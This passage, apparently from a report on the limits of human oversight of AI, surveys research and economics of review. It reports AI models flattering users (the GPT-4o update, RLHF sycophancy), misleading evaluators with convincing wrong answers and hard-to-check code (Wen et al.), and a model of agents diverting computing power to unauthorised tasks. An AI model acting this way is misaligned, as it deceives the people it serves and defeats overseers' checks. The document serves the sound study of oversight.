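Nobody has a general figure for the size of the error, but ratings can be very unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between two texts, and they failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps. In a separate experiment, Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the reward signal. Scores on the standard accuracy test for reward models hardly changed, so a developer who relied on that test could easily miss the damage.

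In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of ratings and removed the least consistent raters. This reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. The inconsistency was also biased in particular directions, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would probably not cancel it out.

### How a slight preference grows

RLHF changes the system that writes the drafts, but the arithmetic is similar. Shapira and colleagues use this arithmetic to explain *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to endorse a user's view even when the facts contradict it. In their idealised account, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

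For example, suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false belief in 30 percent of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time, which gives it a lead of about 0.2 points. With β at 1, the share of agreeing answers rises to 34 percent. With β at 10, it rises to 76 percent, although the raters' preference is as slight as before. (This assumes that all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another.)

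The same process can reduce sycophancy. If raters preferred the correction 55 percent of the time, a β of 10 would cut agreement from 30 percent to about 5 percent. Strong training amplifies the raters' preference in either direction, but it has little effect if the model almost never agreed with the false belief before training, because there are few agreeing answers to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for software that keeps the highest-scoring of several answers. With 100 candidates, an answer that outscores 99 percent of the alternatives becomes about 37 times as likely, and a middle-scoring one almost never appears. So if flattering answers are common among the very highest scores, selection makes them more likely even when they score poorly on average. In tests on several models and datasets, they often found that agreement earned a higher reward, and the models'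 behaviour shifted in every configuration.

### Wrong answers that convinced more people

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a language model to win approval makes its mistakes harder for people to catch. They used small models, which are weak by current standards, and two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators judged 250 questions per task and were paid more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before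 or after RLHF.

The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained to imitate people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other was trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

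| Training signal | Wrong answers approved, before and after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues measured evaluators' miss rate, the share of wrong answers they approved, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three set-ups, while accuracy barely improved. In the first set-up, more than half of the evaluators' verdicts were wrong after training.

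The evaluators worked at least as hard after the training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and after the training they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, a model might start by defending one option and finish by defending the other, which revealed that something was wrong. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. Wrong programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for. Some passed every test an evaluator wrote but failed most of the benchmark's tests.

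### A dispute about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tried to build on this work and concluded that faults in the code probably explain much of the result. During training, the software cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story at all, so they could not check whether an answer was correct. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

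Chandna and colleagues repeated the set-up that used general preferences, but with a newer model that reasoned before answering. They also gave the full story to both this model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose.

They also found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems. It limited programs to 384 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators struggled to read.

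Wen and colleagues stood by their claim in a reply included in an earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* (2025). They said that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source.

Chandna and colleagues found faults in all three set-ups but corrected and re-ran only one. They did not ask people to judge the new answers, so nobody knows whether the 28 percent that were still wrong had become more convincing. Their result is still good evidence that training on approval can make a model much more accurate when the judge has the information needed to check its answers. When the judge lacks that information, the training probably rewards persuasion more. A doctor who rates drafts without seeing the clinic's letter is closer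 to the reward model that was not given the story.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' reactions.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

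The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before release, the model's results on OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later said this was the wrong call.

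The trial with users was a poor check on this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in it. Only the expert testers, who were applying a different standard, noticed something. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns like theirs block a release.

Other evidence also suggests that people like answers that serve them badly. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which AI models validated users more often than people did when judging the same situations, yet users preferred these models to less sycophantic ones and trusted them more. They also cite research on real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which users gave good ratings to exchanges that left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality.

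*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression).

### Checking that strengthens a wrong belief

Wen's evaluators had at most ten minutes, so more time might have improved their ratings. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people about 20 minutes per question and internet access. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and give more weight to, evidence that supports what one already believes.

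The 106 participants were freelancers who each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first gave their own estimate, then read an answer from GPT-4 and estimated again. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" (it was correct 75 percent of the time). Finally, they researched the question online without AI and gave another estimate.

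Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after the research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But their final answers were right 74 percent of the time, and accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75 percent. The pattern also appeared among those who received $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who confirmed any of GPT-4's claims may have become more confident in its conclusion.

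A doctor could make the same mistake with the drafted antibiotic. She looks up the drug, confirms that it treats this infection and that the dose is normal, and feels surer of the order, but she still hasn't learned about the warfarin. If the developer then used her approval in training, the order would count as a carefully checked success.

Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and scored 73 percent on average. Two scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study, but two scored lower than nearly all of them. The group is too small to establish whether people research better without seeing an answer first.

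### Persuasion without intent

A system can become more misleading in this way even if neither it nor its developers intend to deceive anyone. The 100 drafts in the example could come from a program that varied its wording at random, and the winner would still look better than it is, because the selection favours every feature that impresses the reviewer, whether or not it improves the draft. RLHF repeats such selection many times and makes the successful features more common. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that the problem arises whenever the work that wins approval differs from work that has been checked well.

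Wen and colleagues tried to detect the effect with a method that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at recognising faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on the models trained on reviewers' approval. This could be because those models had no hidden plan to find, or because the detector didn't work on them.

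The argument also applies to a tool that takes no actions. Karnofsky's tool would not score its own report by the reader's reaction, but RLHF scores reports this way. The tool only displays text, but the text affects how a reader rates it, and the developer uses the rating to change the tool. This still happens if the tool can't send emails or move money.

### Choosing tools by acceptance rate

A workplace can produce a similar effect without any training. Mitchell and colleagues note that companies often evaluate the agents they use by how many tasks the agents complete and how often users disapprove.

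Suppose a hospital tries two drafting tools on 1,000 orders each. Tool A drafts 10 harmful orders and warns the doctor whenever a record is missing or two doses are almost equally suitable. Doctors reject 8 of the harmful orders and change or reject 92 good ones. Tool B drafts 20 harmful orders, gives no warnings and adds a confident one-sentence justification to each draft. Doctors reject 8 of its harmful orders and only 22 good ones.

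Reviewers accept 90 percent of Tool A's orders, including 2 that could injure patients, and 97 percent of Tool B's, including 12 that could. A hospital that chose by acceptance rate would buy Tool B, and its 12 harmful orders would count in its favour because reviewers accepted them. If the hospital compared ten tools each year and always kept the one with the highest acceptance rate, it would repeat the selection from the 100 drafts on a smaller scale.

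A high acceptance rate can also mean that a tool is good, and doctors who constantly have to correct drafts have a legitimate complaint. To tell a good tool from one that only wins approval, the hospital would have to find out which orders were harmful. It could have pharmacists check a random sample against the patients' full records, though this costs more than counting how often doctors accept the drafts.

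### Changing what training rewards

Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding correctness instead of approval when software can test the answer, as it can for a program or a mathematical proof. Wen and colleagues also trained their models this way, rewarding only the right option or a program that passed every test. Accuracy improved, and the models misled evaluators far less than those trained on the other rewards. On the reading task, however, the explanations remained unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure.

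Tests protect only against the faults they cover. The model that wrote the misleading programs was also trained using tests, but only the two easiest for each problem, while the full benchmark had an average of 34 per problem. A hospital has no automatic test for whether an order is right for a particular patient.

Training for *legibility* rewards answers that are easy to check. One approach, the prover-verifier game, trains a system to give answers that another system can verify. This could counteract the tangled code in Wen's experiment. But if the reward depends on whether people find an answer clear, it again rewards approval, and a wrong answer can be clear. To penalise clear but wrong answers, developers need to know which answers are wrong, which is again difficult on tasks without a test.

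An AI critic could instead help people give better ratings by pointing out possible mistakes. Half of Recchia's participants received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer. Participants with the list were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those without it. Experts judged only about 40 percent of the questions likely to help.

In a separate experiment with 192 people and an older model, those who read arguments for both answers did better on the questions the model got wrong, though not overall. This fits the idea that people need a reason to doubt an answer, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Both experiments used models from 2023, and a current model might be a better critic.

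The weakness remains when AI raters replace human ones. Wu tested 15 language models as judges and swapped their stated preferences, as in the experiment with people. The models detected nearly all the swaps while their earlier reasoning was still in view, but missed more than half once it was removed. Under explicit social pressure, they almost always accepted the change.

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward with a penalty on agreement, and they calculate the smallest penalty that prevents training from making a model more sycophantic. To apply it, developers need to recognise when an answer endorses a user's false belief. The penalty doesn't address other ways of pleasing a rater, such as inventing statistics.

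Consequence-invariant training goes furthest, because it rules out rewards for approval. It removes the pressure to persuade, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes, some of which will look convincing by chance. It also constrains only the developer, so a hospital that tried ten such tools and bought the one whose drafts its doctors accepted most often would again be selecting for approval.

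## Why review gets thinner as output grows

A hospital that buys a tool for drafting orders also decides how many minutes its doctors spend reviewing each draft. The hospital pays for those minutes on every order, while a harmful order costs money only occasionally, and often somebody else pays. These costs can lead a firm to cut review when its tool improves, even if nobody there is tired, biased or careless.

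### How long a firm will pay to check

A simple model shows how this works. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A firm picks the review time t, in minutes, that minimises its cost per output:

cost = wt + p·s·L·exp(−t/τ)

The first term is the cost of the reviewer's time, at w dollars a minute. The second is the firm's expected loss from harmful outputs. A share p of the outputs is harmful, each harmful output that gets through causes a loss of L dollars, and the firm bears a share s of that loss. The factor exp(−t/τ) is the miss rate, which starts at 100 percent with no review and falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) with every τ minutes of review.

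Suppose a minute costs $1, τ is one minute, 1 percent of outputs are harmful, each causes a loss of $10,000, and the firm bears all of it. The firm keeps adding review time until a little more would cost as much as the harm it prevents, which happens when

exp(−t/τ) = wτ / (p·s·L)

If the firm bears the full loss, the right-hand side is 1/100, so it reviews each output for 4.6 minutes and misses 1 percent of the harmful ones. If it bears only a tenth of the loss, the right-hand side is 1/10, so it reviews each output for 2.3 minutes and misses 10 percent of the harmful ones.

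Multiplying the miss rate by p and L gives the average loss that remains after review, including the part that other people bear:

p·L·exp(−t/τ) = wτ/s

The remaining loss does not depend on the harmful share p. It is $1 per output if the firm bears the whole loss and $10 if it bears a tenth. If the developer makes the tool ten times as accurate, so that only 0.1 percent of outputs are harmful, a firm that bears the whole loss cuts its review from 4.6 to 2.3 minutes. Its miss rate then rises from 1 to 10 percent, which keeps the remaining loss at $1. The firm saves $2.30 per output, but the people affected by the outputs are no safer.

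This holds only while some review is worth its cost to the firm. In the example, review is no longer worth its cost once fewer than one output in 10,000 is harmful. The firm then stops reviewing, and further improvements in the tool do reduce harm because there is no review left to cut.

Total harm grows in proportion to volume even if the firm can hire more reviewers at the same wage. If the firm had to check 20,000 outputs a day with the staff it used for 10,000, each output would get 2.3 minutes instead of 4.6, and 20 harmful outputs would get through each day instead of one.

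Less review is sometimes reasonable. A firm that bears the whole loss stops checking when another minute would cost more than the harm it would prevent. Review and harm together then cost $5.60 per output, compared with $12.30 when the firm bears only a tenth of the loss. The model assumes that a sum of money can represent the harm, which an injured patient may not accept.

### How much depends on the curve

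The exact result assumes that every extra minute removes the same proportion of the remaining misses. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, describe this curve as a common choice, but they also use one on which extra effort reduces misses more slowly. If the miss rate is 1/(1 + t/τ), the remaining loss becomes √(pLwτ/s), which does depend on p. With the numbers above and a firm that bears the whole loss, making the tool ten times as accurate reduces the remaining loss from $10 to about $3.20, so patients gain, but by much less than tenfold.

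Reviewers also can't catch some errors however long they look, such as a conflict with a drug that only an outside clinic has on record. If a tenth of harmful outputs cannot be caught in review, the remaining loss under the exponential curve falls from $11 to $2 when the tool improves. The better tool helps here because it prevents errors that no reviewer would have caught.

The prevalence effect works in the other direction. If reviewers need longer to find errors once errors become rare, τ rises and so does the remaining loss. On all these curves, a firm responds to a better tool by reviewing less, which cancels some of the benefit, though how much is an empirical question. The exponential version also suggests that making checking faster is a more reliable way to reduce harm. Halving τ, perhaps by showing the clinic's letter beside the draft, would halve the remaining loss.

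### Paying reviewers to look closely

The firm in the model sets the review time directly. A real firm often can't tell how closely a reviewer is looking, so it may pay for correct results instead. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that paying this way becomes more expensive as AI improves, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. They call the problem the "human-AI contracting paradox".

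A hypothetical reviewer who values her time at $1 a minute can spend 4.6 minutes checking an output and catch 99 percent of errors, or approve it unread. If 1 percent of outputs are wrong, checking raises the chance that the final result is right by just under one percentage point. She would need a bonus of about $465 for each correct result to make checking worthwhile. If only 0.1 percent are wrong, she would need about $4,650.

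Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if a reviewer's pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate p approaches zero. With a simple bonus for each correct answer, the payment grows at least in proportion to 1/p. For more elaborate rules, they derive a minimum that grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p. They assume reviewers care only about money and effort, but a doctor may check an order because she cares about the patient.

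In Huang and colleagues' model, a small difference in a worker's ability to detect errors can be enough to switch them from checking the AI's work to accepting it unchecked. The switch is rational for the worker because checking is no longer worth the effort to them, although the employer might still want it done.

An experiment with recruiters fits this account. According to Collins's *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Those with a weaker AI, which was right 75 percent of the time, stayed more alert and improved with practice. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who ran the experiment, explains the result in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with a model in which more accurate AI gives people less reason to make an effort. Automation bias could produce the same behaviour, so the experiment doesn't establish that the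 recruiters were weighing whether careful review was worth the effort.

### Gwern's competition argument

A firm that wants to keep its reviewers may have rivals that don't. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push firms from tools towards agents, because having a person approve every action slows the work down.

The argument is based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limit on how much a process can speed up when only one of its steps gets faster. Suppose a tool drafts a reply in one minute and a person takes another minute to check it. Removing the check doubles the speed. If a faster tool drafts the reply in six seconds, removing the check cuts the total time from 66 seconds to six, which makes the process 11 times as fast. A firm that keeps the check therefore gives up more speed as the tool improves.

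Gwern adds that the human operator may eventually do more harm than good. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, decided more and more games. Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data and experiments learns more efficiently.

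Competition of this kind raises w in the review-time model. If each minute of delay loses $9 of business on top of the $1 for the reviewer's time, the firm that bears the whole loss cuts its review from 4.6 to 2.3 minutes, and the remaining loss rises from $1 to $10.

Chess is a favourable case for the argument, because the result is clear within hours and the player who removed a useful check loses the game. A firm whose errors hurt other people, or show up years later, can remove a useful check and still grow. Competition therefore removes bad checks more reliably than it preserves good ones, though it does preserve some. Gwern mentions Knight Capital as a firm that could not have many people in its trading loop. Knight itself bore the loss from its faulty code, which gives other trading firms a strong reason to test their software. Gwern also accepts that regulation and the fear of rare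 disasters may slow the move to agents, though he expects the pressure to continue.

### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that human verification will limit growth once AI makes most other work cheap. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task. The cost of verifying the result falls more slowly because it depends on people's time, on experience that takes years to build, and on how long the consequences take to appear. A growing range of tasks therefore becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate many of these tasks anyway, without checking the results.

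The paper's model has a term for how much of the damage from unverified work a firm pays for, which plays the same role as s. A firm spends more on verification when it pays for more of the damage or runs more agents, and less when the agents are better aligned with what people want. The effect of scale is a useful correction to the simpler model, because a firm with many agents gains more from a checking system that serves all of them, so growth can lead it to spend more on verification in total. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how fast the two costs are changing.

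If firms check too little because others bear the loss, making them pay should help. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) gives conditions under which an employee would choose the socially best amount of checking. The expected penalty for a defect has to match the damage it does to others. If audits find one defect in ten, the fine has to be ten times the damage. The fine also has to be collectible, which may be unrealistic if it is $100,000 for an error that causes $10,000 of harm.

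More checking by everyone isn't always an improvement. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing power to tasks the owners never authorised. Owners can pay for verification that reduces the agents' incentive to divert it. If all firms verify more, more computing power goes to useful work, firms compete for workers and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, which restores some of the incentive to divert. Pinter finds that extra verification alone need not make people better off, but that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can. The result applies only loosely to human reviewers, because verification in the model controls agents directly and doesn't involve a person checking each output.

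### A company that doubled its pull requests

Software companies record who reviewed each change, so their records can show how review changes as output grows. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

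The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total output roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
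| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people did more careful review in total, but the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

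Thinner review did not lead to a visible fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the remaining human review and the AI reviewers caught the important problems, or the AI wrote better code that needed less checking. He et al. treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

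The results are also compatible with the review-time model, in which a better tool and less review leave the harm per output unchanged, though the number of failures can still grow. Reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and bug fixes rose 2.6-fold. Without records of the original faults, He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. A reversal also requires somebody to notice the problem, but people who read less of the code may notice less, and a security hole can go undetected for years.

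Reviewers still scrutinised AI-written code. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merge. The company decided which changes got the label, so the labelled changes may have differed from the others in other ways. The company was also enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending, so other companies may see smaller increases in output and less strain on review.

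### Open-source projects

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 percent. Human comments per line fell to 36 percent of their earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes. These figures suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code.

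The share of changes that got any human review held up better, staying near 80 percent where there was no sign of AI use. It was typically about 8 points lower for AI-assisted changes, but the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight. The review rate fell most clearly among accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter, from about 50 percent to below 30. Among projects that were active throughout, it fell only to about 40 percent.

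*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that, in its sample of open-source projects, 79 percent of merged changes that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), however, changes from four of the five agents drew more comments on average than changes by people, although they were merged faster. The extra comments could mean that reviewers paid closer attention or that they found more problems.

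AI reviewers can add to human reviewers' work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10 percent more pull requests and 14 percent more comments on each. Automated agents also submitted more and larger changes. The extra human work may therefore have come from the extra volume, without people checking each line more thoroughly.

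Code review has become lighter before, sometimes without catching fewer errors. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) traces code review back to the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in the 1970s, with trained moderators, checklists and meetings. Later research found that reviewers discovered most defects while preparing alone and found about as many without meetings, so companies could drop the meetings and lose little. Replacing the preparation with AI may be riskier. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI help found more low-severity problems but not more high-severity ones.

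### Seconds per case

Two press reports describe much thinner checks than any of these. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out claims where the treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the software sped up payment for routine procedures, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment.

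In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Anonymous intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

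These accounts rely on internal documents and anonymous sources, and nobody outside the two organisations has measured how many errors the reviewers missed. If the accounts are right, the tool's quality alone can't easily explain the reviewers' speed, especially with an error rate of one in ten. In both cases someone else suffers most from a mistake. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money unless the patient appeals, so its share of the loss may be negative. In the review-time model, such a firm would pay for review only if a law or contract required it.

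Requiring a person to review each case doesn't solve this, because an official may satisfy the requirement by signing after one second. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) warns that public agencies may measure speed and productivity while ignoring a long-term decline in vigilance. He gives no figures for how long officials spend on a case, so his warning describes what could happen and doesn't establish how common it is.

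### Who pays for a missed error

Firms can also add checks, particularly after embarrassing failures. In 2026, after serious incidents with their unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Bodkin and colleagues welcome this but note that neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand the work they approve. A commitment made after a public failure may also weaken once attention moves on, unless someone keeps enforcing it.

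Liability, insurers and customers can all create a more lasting incentive by making the firm bear more of the loss. In the original example, raising the firm's share from a tenth to the whole doubles review time and cuts the remaining loss by nine-tenths. Catalini and colleagues expect firms that can verify AI work cheaply to sell it with guarantees, because these firms can afford to pay for the occasional failure.

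Liability, insurance and customer demand each have limits as incentives for review. A firm worth $1 million can't pay for a $10 million accident, so it bears at most a tenth of the loss whatever a court decides. Insurance solves that problem for the victim, but it encourages review only if the premium depends on how well the firm checks. A firm that pays the same premium either way has less reason to check than it had without insurance. Customers will pay extra for careful review if they can recognise it. A company buying software might do so by asking for the review records, but a patient with a signed drug order can't tell whether the doctor spent five minutes or five seconds checking it.

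## How law and contracts assign the duty

If an AI tool drafts a drug order that injures a patient, the patient may have a claim against the doctor, the hospital or the tool's developer. Developers use contracts to make the user responsible for checking the tool's output. Legislators have accepted part of that arrangement and reversed other parts.

### Terms of service and on-screen notices

ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes and a request to check important information. Under the terms of use that OpenAI published in December 2024, users must evaluate outputs for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing them. Users also agree not to use an output about a person for decisions that could materially affect that person, such as medical or hiring decisions. The terms cap OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous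 12 months, so a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240.

The on-screen notice probably does little to reduce the miss rate, since a similar prompt in Skitka's flight simulator had no significant effect. It may still help the developer show in court that it told users to check.

Terms of service bind only the people who accept them. The woman on warfarin accepted no such terms, so the hospital's contract with the developer can't take away her claim. Some countries also limit the liability a business can exclude by contract. In Britain, for example, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

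A company that deploys a tool can't always make its customers responsible for checking the tool's output. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. A page on the airline's website said he could not, and Air Canada argued that he could have found the right answer there. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him. It saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was more accurate than another.

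Business customers can sometimes get better terms. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims over the products' output, as long as the customers keep the safety filters on. Developers can evidently take responsibility for some consequences of their tools' outputs when customers want it enough.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

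The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit, policing and medical devices. It divides the duty to oversee these systems between the developer, which it calls the *provider*, and the deployer.

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its outputs, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

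The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article doesn't list time separately, but a court could treat enough time as part of that support.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them days before the original deadline of 2 August. Under the new dates in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products that have their own EU safety rules have until 2 August 2028. A tool that drafts drug orders would probably count as a medical device and so fall under the later date.

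Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's division of duties does not match the causes of automation bias. The Act mentions the bias only in the provider's duties. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but how far people defer to a machine also depends on their workload, training and working environment, which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could reasonably read a similar duty for deployers into Article 26. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat their own duty as only a requirement to include a notice about automation bias.

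Proving a breach would be difficult. A single bad approval rarely proves automation bias, since careful people also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the conditions of the review and the time stamps on decisions. For example, an expert could conclude from the time stamps alone that a doctor who signed 60 orders in a minute hadn't reviewed them properly.

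Some decisions also have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues in which a provider defines unfair hiring as selecting women at less than 80 percent of the rate for men. If ten men and ten women apply and the system selects four men and three women for interview, the ratio is 75 percent. The selection fails the provider's test by one person, yet the deployer may reasonably judge it fair. A court would struggle to decide whether a reviewer who approved the selection had missed an error.

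An older EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for deployers to avoid this rule by adding a human signature. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculated credit scores, which lenders used to decide whom to lend to. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

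### The FDA's test for decision-support software

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check a tool helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. Congress decided in 2016 that some software for health professionals is not a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four criteria that such software must meet. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines. It must support a professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

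For the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data it used and how well it did in clinical tests. It also recommends that the output show what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing data. In the warfarin case, if the draft showed that the tool had no medication records from outside clinics, the doctor would have a reason to look for them or ask the patient.

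Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA notes that automation bias also increases under time pressure. In one of its examples, software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems can be exempt from device rules, but similar software that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours cannot. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support CDS Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

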